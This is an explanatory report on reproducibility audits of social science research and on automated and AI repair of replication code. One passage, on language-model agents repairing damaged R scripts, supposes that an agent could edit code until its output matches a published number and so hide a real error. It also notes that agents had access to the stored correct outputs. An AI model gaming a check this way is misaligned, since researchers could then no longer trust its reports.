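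The sample also ends in 2018, just before the American Economic Association began its checks. By mid-2025, the share of the 62 journals requiring data had risen from 27% to 52%, and the share running reproducibility checks from 3% to 19%. An audit of papers from the 2020s would probably find data for many more of them. It would be cheaper if software could do some of the analysts' work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tests language models on that task using SCORE's studies.

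## Institute for Replication audits of articles with shared data and code

The SCORE team could not get data for most of its papers. The Institute for Replication (I4R), led by the economist Abel Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, concentrates on recent articles whose authors have posted their data and code. It recruits teams of researchers to rerun the code, look for mistakes in it, and test how much the results depend on the authors' choices. In 2026 it reported on 110 articles in economics and political science and on 64 in the journal *Psychological Science*.

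Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe the larger audit in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. It covered 79 economics articles and 31 political science articles published in 2022 and 2023 in twelve leading journals, including five of the American Economic Association's. All twelve journals require authors to share data and code, and nine also have someone run the code before publication.

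### How the replication games work

Most of the reports came from "replication games", one-day events for PhD students, faculty and other researchers with a PhD. Despite the name, participants mainly do reproductions and robustness checks. About three weeks beforehand, the organisers offer each team of three to five people a shortlist of about five articles in their subfield. The team picks one, reads it, looks through the replication package and divides up the work. After the event, the team writes a report using a standard template.

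The games last a day, but teams spent 13 days on an article on average. About 8% spent more than 100 days, typically because they had found a serious error and had to discuss it with the authors. Eleven games produced 83 of the 110 reports, and researchers recommended by I4R's board wrote the other 27.

I4R sends each report to the original authors before releasing it, and publishes any response with the report. About 95% of the authors it contacted replied. Disagreements remained over 23% of the articles, mostly about whether a robustness check was valid. In the end, no author denied that a coding error existed, though some disputed how much it mattered.

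The format has attracted many volunteers. I4R's *Games & Events* page lists 85 games in more than 25 countries. The institute also used the format for its 2024 trial comparing teams with and without ChatGPT.

### What the 85% includes

Each team rated its article on BITSS's ten-level scale. Brodeur and colleagues count an article as reproducible if it reaches level 5, where the results can be reproduced from the final analysis data, or level 10, where they can also be reproduced from the raw data. Over 85% of the articles reached one of these levels. For the rest, authors had shared only part of the data or code, or the code stopped before finishing or gave different results.

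The standard was fairly lenient. Teams corrected file paths and installed missing software without counting either as a failure. They rated only the claims they chose to investigate, so an error in another table would not lower the score. Authors also often helped teams get the code working.

Most of the successes were probably at level 5. The article puts the share of packages with raw data and complete cleaning code at about 30% in the main text and about 45% in the methods section. Even if the higher figure is right, at least 40 percentage points of the 85% success rate must come from articles that teams reproduced only from the final data. The scale can also favor articles that share less code. An article with working analysis code but broken cleaning code gets level 9, which counts as a failure, while one shared without cleaning code can get level 5, which counts as a success.

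The I4R audits are a better test of whether outsiders can use the packages than the AEA's own totals. Herbert and colleagues' undergraduates fully reproduced 42% of the articles they tried from one AEA journal before the association began its checks. The I4R teams had more training and more help, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

Brodeur and colleagues also randomly sampled ten empirical articles per journal per year. The share with a replication package rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came in the first year after the appointment, which is hard to explain by a gradual change in researchers' habits.

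### Who chose the articles

The 110 articles are not a random sample even of these twelve journals. I4R drew up the shortlists, and most teams then chose their own articles. When asked why they chose them, about 45% of teams mentioned the article's methods, 36% the journal and 25% how long the results would take to reproduce. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), the discussion-paper version of the audit, reports that about 19% also mentioned the size of the package. Choosing short, quick packages should raise the reproduction rate, since they have less code that could fail.

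Teams could also choose articles because they distrusted the results, which would lower the rate. Only 3.6% gave their prior beliefs about the findings as a reason, so this effect is probably small.

The requirement that at least the final data be available creates a larger bias, because it favours some kinds of research over others. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* cites a count of more than 1,000 articles in economics journals with data policies. In that count, 55% of the data that authors had collected themselves was available along with the code, compared with only 13% of administrative data, such as tax or school records.

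The reproduction rate also depends on which journals are sampled. Brodeur checked 75 articles from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which also requires authors to share data. Only 14 linked to a replication package. Another 13 reported using confidential data, and 47 had no package or promised the files on request. When he emailed the authors who had not provided a package, seven supplied one. In a journal like this, an outsider would be able to reproduce far fewer than 85% of all articles, even if all 14 packages worked perfectly.

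Timing may also have biased the audit. It covers only the first 110 reports that teams completed, and serious errors made the work take longer, so the missing reports may include a higher share of articles with serious errors.

Brodeur and colleagues accept that their rate may be an optimistic upper bound. It is a reasonable estimate for recent articles with public data in journals that enforce their rules, but not for the social sciences as a whole.

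### Errors that survive a successful reproduction

Teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, not counting trivial problems such as missing software. Ten studies had errors in the control variables, eight in the sample, five in the main explanatory variable and four in the outcome. Others had errors in the estimation or the calculation of standard errors, and some had several kinds. Errors were more common in economics studies (26%) than in political science studies (16%), perhaps because economics packages contain more code.

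Many of these errors did not change the conclusions, but some were serious. In one or more studies, the data contained a very large number of duplicated rows, the code marked the wrong people or places as treated, or the authors used a different model from the one they described. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* points out that code can run without an error on data with duplicated rows and match the article's results perfectly.

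For example, suppose the state's wage records in the bus-pass study have two rows per person, one for each quarter of the six months. The cleaning script adds up each person's days worked and writes the total on both rows. It should then delete one row, but the authors forget this step, so the final analysis data have 2,300 rows for 1,150 people.

Everyone appears exactly twice, so the average in each group stays the same and the coefficient is still 3.1. But the regression treats the copies as additional people. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so doubling the rows makes the standard error too small by a factor of about √2. Without the duplicates, it would be about 1.7 instead of the published 1.2, and the p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

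The article could still reach level 10. Its regression table would list 2,300 observations, and a reader might assume each person was measured twice. Someone would have to count how often each person's identifier appears in the data, or read the cleaning script closely, to find the mistake. The duplicates would be harder to recognise if the authors shared only the final data and removed the identifiers for privacy.

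A mismatch between the text and the code can go undetected in the same way. Authors may write that they clustered standard errors by state, to allow for similar outcomes among people in the same state, while their code clusters at some other level. The code still produces the published table, so only comparing it with the article's description would reveal the problem.

The true share of studies with errors is probably higher than 26 in 110, because teams will have missed some errors and could not check data-cleaning code that authors had not shared.

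Besides rerunning the code, some teams rewrote the analysis in other software or without looking at the original program. Of 23 such attempts, three produced major differences and ten minor ones. In a separate case, a team ran the original code in a different version of R, and about half of the main claims no longer held. R changed its default method of generating random numbers in version 3.6.0, so the same code made different random draws. The team would not have seen how much the findings depended on those draws if it had used the same version as the original study.

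### Changing the analysis

I4R's teams could choose their own robustness checks. Of 2,695 reanalyses of originally significant estimates, 72% produced a significant result with the same sign. The rate was 71% in economics and 78% in political science.

| What the team changed | Reanalyses | Still significant, same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variable | 96 | 45% |
| Sample | 966 | 64% |
| Method for standard errors and p-values | 121 | 74% |
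| Weights | 66 | 74% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |

A single reanalysis can appear in more than one row. Teams also made 370 comparisons using new data, such as a later survey wave, and the original result held in 87% of them. But only 15 reports included new data, so this figure comes from a few studies.

The median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the published one, though individual results varied widely and 6% changed sign. Significance dropped partly because many published results were close to the threshold. In the 2024 version of the audit, about 57% of estimates that started with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 stayed below 0.05, compared with about 78% of those that started below 0.01. The published p-values also cluster just below 0.05, while those from the reanalyses do not. Brodeur and colleagues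 take this as strong evidence of publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others.

More experienced teams found lower robustness, which suggests that the overall rate of 72% would have been lower if all the teams had been as experienced. Teams reanalysed an average of about 60 statistics per article and up to 421, so some articles weigh much more heavily than others. A result that loses significance in one check is not necessarily false, since the original analysis may have been the better one.

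In another project, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues had more than 450 researchers reanalyse the data from 100 papers published between 2009 and 2018, each testing a specific claim. According to a summary by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), *Same Data, Divergent Results*, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, which is similar to the I4R figure. But the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations, a much larger drop than in the I4R audit. One likely reason is that I4R's teams had the original code and usually changed one kind of decision at a time, which keeps most of the analysis the same. The reanalysed papers were also older and covered more fields than I4R's.

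### Psychological Science

I4R spent two years on a similar project with *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) summarise it in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*. Sixty-seven teams wrote reports on 64 of the 146 eligible articles from 2024 and 2025. They followed a standard protocol and assessed each article from two starting points.

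| Result | From final analysis data | From raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproduced | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partly reproduced | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproduced | 9.0% | 37.3% |

These are shares of the 67 reports, so a few articles count more than once.

Most of the gap between the 58.2% in psychology and the 85% in economics and political science comes from different denominators. The 85% covers articles for which teams had at least some final data, while the 58.2% covers all 67 cases in the psychology audit, only 50 of which had complete final data available. If all 39 full reproductions were among those 50, the psychology rate rises to 78%. Prior checks at most of the economics and political science journals could account for the remaining difference.

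An earlier check of the same journal, *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, covered 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 with shared data. The checkers reproduced the target values in nine articles without help and in six more with the authors' help. Unclear descriptions of the analysis caused most of the failures. The sample is too small, and the rules too different, to tell whether the journal has improved since.

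### Why raw data are harder to work with

The full reproduction rate in psychology is 30 percentage points lower when starting from raw data than from final data. Turning raw data into final data involves many decisions that an article may barely describe.

In an online experiment, for example, researchers may merge the answers with a separate file of response times, drop people who answered implausibly fast, reverse the scores on negatively worded questions, and average ten answers into one measure of mood. If the article does not give the cut-off for "implausibly fast", someone starting from the raw data has to guess it.

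Authors share raw data and cleaning scripts less often than final datasets and analysis scripts. Complete raw data and complete cleaning scripts were each available for only 46.3% of the articles, while 74.6% had complete final datasets and 70.1% had complete analysis scripts.

A rough calculation suggests that missing files account for most of the gap. Complete raw data were available for 31 articles, and teams fully reproduced 19 articles from raw data. If those 19 were all among the 31, the success rate with complete raw data was 61%, compared with 78% with complete final data. If the rate with complete raw data had also been 78%, the overall rate from raw data would still have been only 36%, because so many packages lacked the files. Missing raw data would then explain about 22 points of the 30-point gap, and missing or faulty cleaning steps the other eight. The eight points may understate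 how hard the cleaning is to repeat, since authors who share raw data are probably more careful than those who don't.

Preregistration, in which researchers post their plan before doing the study, could in principle supply the missing details. Fifty of the 67 reports concerned articles with at least one preregistered study, but fewer than half of the plans described how the authors would clean the data. The published analysis departed from the plan in 42 of the 50 cases, and the authors disclosed none of the departures in 17 of those 42.

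Teams found a coding error or a statistical reporting problem in 42 of the 67 cases. In 17 of these, at least one problem could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation. Those 17 are a quarter of all cases, which is close to the share of studies with coding errors in the audit of economics and political science, though the two audits defined errors differently.

Teams reproduced articles with clear instructions more often. Starting from the final data, they fully reproduced 14 of the 16 articles whose README they considered clear, 14 of 29 with an unclear README and 11 of 22 with none. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio warn that the groups are small and that a clear README may just reflect an organised author. If instructions themselves helped, one would expect articles with an unclear README to be reproduced somewhat more often than those with none, but they were not.

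Some packages also seemed to have changed after publication. Most were on the Open Science Framework, a free repository whose standard storage lets authors keep editing their files. When a number does not match, a later checker may be unable to tell whether the mistake was in the original package or was introduced by an edit. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio recommend repositories that keep permanent versions, and they want journals to ask for the package while an article is still under revision.

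## Automatic reruns of archived R code and the errors that stop them

The audits described so far relied on people, who can correct a file path that points to somebody else's laptop. A program that downloads deposited code, runs it and records the outcome takes far less labor, so it can cover thousands of scripts. But such programs have mostly recorded only whether a script finishes without an error, which is a weaker test than whether its output matches the article.

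The two main studies of this kind in the social sciences used R, which is free, unlike Stata. R's add-ons are officially called packages, but many users call them libraries, a name that avoids confusion with replication packages.

### Nine thousand files from Harvard Dataverse

For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues downloaded 2,109 replication packages from Harvard Dataverse, a public repository used mostly by social scientists. The packages dated from 2010 to July 2020 and contained 9,078 R files.

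Each package ran on a cloud computer that had R and about 200 popular libraries, but nothing from the author's own machine. The system ran each file in three versions of R (released in 2015, 2019 and 2020) and counted it as a success if it finished in at least one. It allowed one hour per file and five hours per package.

The system ran the files once as deposited and once after an automatic cleaning step, which made a few mechanical edits:

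- It replaced any command that set a working folder with one that pointed to the downloaded files.
- It cut file paths down to the file name, so "/Dropbox/my_datafile.csv" became "my_datafile.csv".
- It converted unusual text encodings to a standard one.
- It added a command to install any library that was missing.

| Outcome | As deposited | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 952 | 1,472 |
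| Stopped with an error | 2,878 | 2,223 |
| Ran out of time | 3,829 | 3,719 |
| Success rate, leaving out time-outs | 25% | 40% |
| Success rate, counting time-outs as failures | 12% | 20% |

Trisovic and colleagues exclude files that timed out, half of the total, from their success rate because some might have finished eventually. If all of them had finished successfully, the success rate after cleaning would have been 70%, so the true rate could be anywhere between 20% and 70%.

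The abstract gives different failure rates, 74% before cleaning and 56% after. These cover only files that either finished or stopped with an error in both runs, 2,335 scripts by the count in Simonsohn (2022), *Groundhog 2.0*. They measure the effect of cleaning better because they compare the same files. Cleaning fixed about a quarter of the scripts that had failed and broke none that had worked.

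Missing libraries were the largest problem. According to ecosyste.ms' *dataverse-r-study*, a copy of the project's documentation, library errors stopped 850 scripts before cleaning (about half of the failures) and 496 afterwards (38%). Cleaning also removed every error caused by setting a working directory, but most of the repaired scripts then ran into another, more complex error.

The test itself caused some failures. The system put all of a package's files in one folder, so a script that correctly looked for "data/wages.csv" would probably have failed until the cleaning step removed "data/". Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, picked three scripts that the study had recorded as failures and ran them on his own computer, where two worked without changes. Three scripts are too few to estimate how often this happened, but the 74% failure rate probably overstates how much of the code is broken.

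### Projects on the Open Science Framework

Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, tried a more careful way of supplying the libraries. They started with 296 projects in psychology and the social sciences on the Open Science Framework (OSF). In 32 of these, the scripts had since been deleted, renamed or restricted by their authors. Of the remaining 264 projects, 261 had no file listing the software the code needed.

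Their program therefore scanned each script for the libraries it used and wrote the missing list. It then built a container, a closed software environment with its own operating system files, version of R and libraries, and ran the scripts inside it. The program could not build a container for 15 projects, sometimes because it had misidentified a variable or file path as a library name.

In the other 249 projects, 119 of 460 scripts finished (26%). All scripts finished in 40 of these projects, some in 34, and none in 175.

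This is close to the 25% for uncleaned code on Dataverse, even though Saju and colleagues installed the libraries they could detect. The rates are close partly because Saju and colleagues did not repair file paths, and partly because Trisovic and colleagues tried each file with three versions of R. The rate is similar in ecology. In *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers*, all the code ran for 36 of 133 papers (27%), and longer code was less likely to run.

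In SCORE, by comparison, nearly 63% of papers with data and code were push-button reproductions. The samples differ, and SCORE counted papers, not scripts. A person rerunning code also knows which file to start with and which error to ignore, which probably explains much of the gap.

### A script that finishes may not reproduce anything

A file that only defines functions for other scripts will finish without calculating any numbers, and both studies would count it as a success. A script can also finish but print the wrong coefficient. Conversely, a script may print every number in the article and then fail because it cannot save a graph.

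Trisovic and colleagues checked three packages, chosen at random from the 127 in which every file had finished running. In the first, two of the three output logs contained the same tables as the authors' logs, and the third differed in some decimals. The second package printed two correlation coefficients but could not save its plot. The third printed its estimates but not its graphs. They take this as a sign that code which runs will usually reproduce the original results, though three packages are very little evidence.

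Results were less encouraging in a much larger study that they cite. Pimentel and colleagues ran hundreds of thousands of Jupyter notebooks, files that store code together with its output, and compared the new output with the stored output. About 24% finished, but only 4% gave the same results. Many of the notebooks were drafts or class exercises, so published research code probably does better.

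### What stops a script

Saju and colleagues sorted the 341 failed scripts by the error message that stopped them.

| Error | Share of failed scripts |
|---|---|
| Library missing | 26.1% |
| Invalid file or folder path | 19.1% |
| Object or function missing | 18.2% |
| System component failed to load | 8.5% |
| Library failed to install | 8.2% |
| File could not be read | 7.9% |
| Other | 12.0% |

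The table counts only one error per script, because R stops at the first one. It also describes error messages rather than their causes, and one cause can produce different messages. For example, a missing data file may lead R to report an invalid path, an unreadable file or a missing object.

Missing files are the hardest problem to repair, because editing the code can't supply a file that the researchers never deposited. In the ecology study, missing or misnamed files were the most common cause of failure, affecting 45 papers. Some AI agent runs in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also failed because the package lacked an input file.

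Often the package includes the file, but the script has the wrong path. An absolute path such as "C:/Users/maria/buspass/wages.csv" exists only on the author's computer. A program can shorten it automatically, unless two folders contain files with the same name. Authors may also rename files before depositing them and forget to update the code. The Odum Institute's *Common Issues*, a guide to problems in journal packages, lists typing errors in file names as frequent. If a script refers to "final.csv" but the package contains "final_v2.csv" and "final_new.csv", the reproducer should check which one has the right columns and number of rows.

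An undeclared library is one that the script uses but never loads. The script works for the author, who loaded the library earlier in the same session, but fails in a new session. To fix it, someone has to work out from the function names which library is needed, although different libraries sometimes use the same name for different functions. A declared library can also fail if its maintainers have withdrawn it or if its current version no longer works with the installed version of R. Someone then has to find an older version.

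Run order matters when one script reads a file that another creates. Trisovic and colleagues could not detect the intended order, so their system may sometimes have run the last step first. A README or numbered file names would show the order. Without these, a reproducer can work it out from the files that each script reads and writes.

Differences between operating systems also cause some failures. Windows normally treats "Final.csv" and "final.csv" as the same file, while Linux, which most automatic systems use, treats them as different. Other scripts fail because a system component is missing, or because they contain interactive commands that only work when someone has RStudio, a popular R editor, open. The usual repair is to install the component or remove the interactive command.

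Random numbers rarely stop a script, but they can change its results. Many methods use random samples, and R draws different ones on each run unless the script sets a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random sequence. Without a seed, nobody can recover the original draws, so a reproducer can only run the script many times and check whether the published number falls within the range of results.

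### A script with several faults

Suppose the bus-pass researchers wrote this script in 2018 on a Windows laptop, using R 3.5. The script calculates the effect of the pass, then estimates its standard error by bootstrapping, or recalculating the effect on many random samples drawn from the same people.

```r
setwd("C:/Users/maria/buspass")                         # 1
people <- read.csv("Final.csv")                         # 2
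people <- filter(people, moved == 0)                    # 3
people$days <- as.numeric(people$days)                  # 4
effect <- function(d) coef(lm(days ~ pass, d))["pass"]  # 5
set.seed(2017)                                          # 6
draws <- replicate(500, effect(
  people[sample(nrow(people), replace = TRUE), ]))      # 7
c(effect(people), sd(draws))                            # 8
```

The package also contains a cleaning script, prepare.R, and the two raw data files, but no README. A reproducer runs the script above on Linux in a recent version of R.

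The script stops at line 1 because the folder does not exist. The reproducer deletes the line, and the script stops at line 2 because there is no file called "Final.csv". The reproducer searches the package, finds that prepare.R creates the file, and runs it first. Line 2 fails again because prepare.R has named the file "final.csv", with a lowercase f.

With the name corrected, the script stops at line 3 with an error that the object "moved" cannot be found, although the data have a column with that name. The authors meant to use the filter function from dplyr, a library for handling data, but never loaded the library. R therefore used its built-in function of the same name, which does something else and does not look for "moved" among the columns. Adding library(dplyr) fixes the error. An automatic system that read only the error message might have searched for a missing variable.

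After four repairs, none of which changed the analysis, the script finishes. It prints an effect of 2.4 days, but the article has 3.1.

### Code that runs and gives other numbers

The difference comes from line 4. Suppose the "days" column contains the word "unknown" for a few people, so R reads the whole column as text. Before version 4.0.0, released in 2020, R by default turned text columns into categories and stored each category as a code number. Converting such a column to numbers returned the codes instead of the original values.

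Simonsohn (2021) gives an example in *Groundhog* with the text values 10, 50 and 20. The older version of R sorts the categories as 10, 20, 50 and numbers them 1, 2, 3, so it converts the column to 1, 3, 2. Version 4.0.0 returns 10, 50, 20.

In the bus-pass script, the published 3.1 is meaningless because it comes from a regression on code numbers. The newer version of R uses the real number of days and treats "unknown" as missing. A reproducer who goes back to R 3.5 will get exactly 3.1, so the article will count as reproduced.

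Line 7 gives different results because R 3.6.0 changed the random sampling method in 2019, which also affected a study in the I4R audit. The same seed now selects different people, so the standard error might change from 1.20 to 1.24. This difference is harmless here, but more draws would make the result more stable. A reproducer can test whether the change explains a mismatch by adding a command that restores the old sampling method.

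Libraries change far more often than R itself. In June 2016, dplyr changed its function for removing duplicate rows so that by default it kept only the columns used to find the duplicates. A script that needs one of the other columns will then stop with an error. Other changes alter results without warning. R-bloggers' *Reproducibility* describes how the data journalist Timo Grossenbacher reran an unchanged analysis after two years and got different results because a newer version of dplyr had dropped some rows during data preparation.

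Simonsohn counted 123 updates in less than two years to the eight libraries used by one published paper and the other libraries they depend on. If each update had a 1% chance of breaking the code, the chance that at least one did would be 71%. With a 0.1% chance, it would be about 12%. These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the real probability, and updates to the same library are not independent.

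The Dataverse study could not detect such changes, because a file that finished in all three versions of R would have counted as a success even if each version gave a different result.

### What containers and lock files can fix

A lock file lists the exact version of every library that a project uses, so that someone else can install the same ones. A container also includes R itself and the system components it depends on. Even with identical libraries, these components can cause slightly different results on different operating systems, as Oset (2026) notes in *Reproducible computing in R with Nix and {rix}*.

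Authors rarely provide lock files or instructions for building a container. Trisovic and colleagues found only four lock files in about 2,000 replication packages. Saju and colleagues found no lock files and one set of container instructions in 264 projects.

For older code, someone has to guess the versions. Simonsohn's groundhog library takes a date and loads libraries as they were on that date. He used it on the third script he had picked from the Dataverse study. The script needed the bife library, and it failed both in the current version of R and in a 2018 version with the newest bife that would install there. It worked with the bife that was current in late 2018. *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis* (2026) proposes using the functions a script calls, as well as the study's dates, to narrow down the versions.

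Both methods need an archive of old versions, which can close. Microsoft had saved a daily copy of R's main library collection since 2014, but the blog Data Colada declared that archive dead in April 2023. Choosing versions by date is also only a guess at what the authors had installed, since many people go months without updating.

A container or lock file fixes problems with software versions. It does not supply a missing data file or put the scripts in the right order, and a script that downloads data from a website may still get different data next year. Containers and lock files also preserve mistakes. In a container with R 3.5, the bus-pass script would return 3.1 for as long as the container works. Running old code in both its original environment and a current one is more informative than running it in either alone, because a difference between the results shows where to look for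 mistakes.

### Metacheck, a check based on rules

Many of these faults look much the same in every script, so ordinary software can find them before publication. The psychologist Daniel Lakens's blog post *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (The 20% Statistician, October 2026) presents a tool that does this with fixed rules, without AI. Related parts of the tool can optionally use a language model to work out which files belong to which study.

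The tool looks for absolute paths, file names that no longer match the code, libraries that the script does not load, and files that the code loads but the authors have not shared. It then runs the code and compares the results with those in the paper, which also reveals reported numbers that the code never computes. Metacheck's website accepts a paper or a link to a repository and runs code in both R and Python.

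Running a stranger's code is risky because a script can delete files or send private data over the internet. Metacheck can therefore run each script in a container that has no internet access and works on a copy of the files. By default, it stops each script after ten minutes. The container comes with about 750 R libraries often used in psychology research, so most papers need few new installations. The library versions will not always match those the authors used.

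Lakens demonstrates the tool on two versions of a paper about a small classroom experiment. In one, the code computes every number in the text. In the other, he typed the results by hand, left a value in the data that the reported analysis had excluded, reported some results that the code does not compute, and added an error that stops the code before the last analysis. Because Lakens developed the tool and prepared both papers himself, the demonstration can't show how often the tool would succeed with other people's packages or how many false alarms it would raise.

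The tool is most useful to authors and journals before publication, when the author can still supply a missing file. For an old package whose author has moved on, the tool can find the fault, but someone still has to repair it.

### Repair by language models

In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) tested whether language models can do the repairs. They took five studies from the OSF collection whose code both ran in a recent version of R and reproduced the published results. They then created 130 test cases by damaging copies of the code with the kinds of faults that the large rerun studies had found.

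The cases fall into three levels of difficulty. The easiest have faults such as wrong paths, missing libraries and typos. The middle level adds outdated libraries, missing variables or small gaps in the code. The hardest cases are missing whole functions or blocks of analysis, often with simpler faults in several files as well. A repair counted as successful only if its output matched the original code's stored output.

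The first method was repeated prompting. A program ran the script and sent the code and the error log to a language model, which returned a corrected version. If that version also failed, the program sent back the new error, up to five times. Some prompts also included the article's text, and the fullest ones added the study's other scripts and more detailed instructions.

The extra material helped most when code was missing. In the hardest cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 43% of the time with only the script and the log, and 71% with the fullest prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 59% to 73%. This makes sense because an error log can show that a function is missing, but the article may explain what it was supposed to calculate.

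The second method gave agents up to 20 minutes per case. Shah and colleagues tested two scaffolds, OpenCode and Claude Code, both with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. They also used this model for prompting, so the two methods can be compared on the same model.

| Difficulty | Repeated prompting, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Middle | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
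| Hardest | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents did better than repeated prompting at every level of difficulty. Their lead was largest in the easiest cases, where repeated prompting did no better than in the hardest ones. A likely reason is that correcting a path requires knowing which files exist and where they are. An agent can find this out by listing the folder's contents, but a model given only the script and an error message has no way to check.

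The success rates for the easiest cases cannot all be based on the same number of cases. The agents' rates match 22 and 26 successes out of 27, while the 52.9% rate for prompting matches 18 out of 34, so the agents' results may leave out some runs. Even if seven cases were left out and Claude Code had failed in all of them, its rate would be 76%, still well above that of prompting.

A second concern is that the correct outputs were stored in the same container as the agents. Shah and colleagues read the logs and found that no agent had opened these outputs before finishing its repair, but the setup did not prevent it. The original code was also public, so the models may have seen some of it during training. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably repair more.

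The larger limitation is that every fault in the test had a known repair. All the data were present, and the undamaged code gave the right answer in a recent version of R. Real replication packages may lack a data file, contain an earlier draft of the code, or need a library version that nobody recorded. The 130 cases also come from five studies, so they cover few types of analysis.

The test also did not include faults that leave the script running. An agent given the bus-pass script could make the same four repairs and get 2.4 instead of the published 3.1. It would then have to decide whether the mismatch came from its own repair, a change in R, or an error in the article. If it kept editing until the output was 3.1, it would hide the error. In all 130 test cases the correct outcome was a match, but for some real packages it is a report that the published number does not reproduce.

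## The 2024 trial of research teams with and without ChatGPT

In 2024 the Institute for Replication ran a trial to find out whether researchers check articles better with a language model, and how much of the checking the model can do when they leave the work to it. Some teams used no AI, some used OpenAI's ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to leave nearly all the work to ChatGPT. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*.

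The teams mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, so the trial is poor evidence of what AI can do now. It is still useful evidence of how people work with AI.

### How the trial worked

The institute held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. The organisers randomly formed teams of about three people who used the same software, either Stata or R. They then randomly assigned 33 of the 103 teams to be human-only, 35 to be AI-assisted and 35 to be AI-led.

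The teams worked on 12 articles from leading social science journals. The organisers chose articles in which the institute had found coding errors but had not yet published them, so that the errors would not be in ChatGPT's training data or on the internet.

At nine in the morning, each team received the article, its appendix and the replication package. From the second event on, teams also received pictures of the tables or figures to reproduce. They had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. Every participant became a co-author of the study, regardless of how their team did.

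Human-only teams could not use any AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they wanted, but no other AI tool. Both groups that used ChatGPT had an hour of training first.

The organisers did not let AI-led teams read the article or look at the data or code. Team members had to upload these files to ChatGPT where possible, and could ask it to summarise the article. They first had to ask ChatGPT to run the analysis. If that failed, they could run code on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had given them. Without its help, they could change only file paths and the software set-up. The organisers trusted the teams to follow these rules, but also required them to hand over their chats.

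### Results

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average time, successful teams | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

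AI-led teams reproduced far fewer results than the other two groups, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Human-only and AI-assisted teams did not differ detectably. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI assistance runs from a 14-point drop in the reproduction rate to an 11-point rise, so the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. However, ChatGPT could not have helped much, because 94% of human-only teams succeeded without it.

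The organisers called an error major if it could in theory affect the article's claims. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, gives examples. An article on terrorism in Europe recorded zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the European Union. The terrorism database covered only EU members, so those entries should have been marked as missing. An article on housing discrimination adjusted for differences between cities, but the city names contained many spelling mistakes, and the program treated each spelling as a separate city.

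Teams missed an average of about 85% of the known errors in their article. The trial's published regression results imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The organisers had told every team that there were errors to find, so a reader who doesn't expect any would probably do worse.

The number of false errors that teams reported did not differ detectably between the groups. But because AI-led teams found so few real errors, false ones made up a larger share of their reports. If the counts in the table leave out false errors, about half of the errors AI-led teams reported were false, compared with about a fifth for human-only teams. These shares are rough because the counts are small.

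The organisers rated a robustness check as good if it was clear, feasible, relevant to the study's method and not already in the article. Six AI-led teams proposed no good checks, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated something the authors had done. Someone who has not read the article can't easily notice such a repeat.

### Why AI-led teams failed so often

In April 2025 the researchers held six focus groups with 25 participants from the trial. People from AI-led teams described three technical problems. ChatGPT lost track of earlier material in long chats, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. It referred to files and folders that did not exist. It also got stuck in long debugging loops, in which each correction led to another error. Participants also said that ChatGPT was overconfident and that they grew tired of writing prompts.

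These problems are consistent with how the teams had to work. ChatGPT could run Python, but the replication packages were in Stata or R, so it had to either translate the analysis into Python or write code for a team member to run, who then pasted back any error message. OpenAI also limited the size of uploads (about 50 megabytes for a spreadsheet). At the first two events, each user could send at most 100 messages every three hours.

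With the bus-pass package, for example, ChatGPT might write code that opens "data/clean_wages.csv", a file that does not exist. Team members could correct the path, but they could not read the code to learn that they needed "final.csv". They would have to ask ChatGPT, which might suggest another wrong name.

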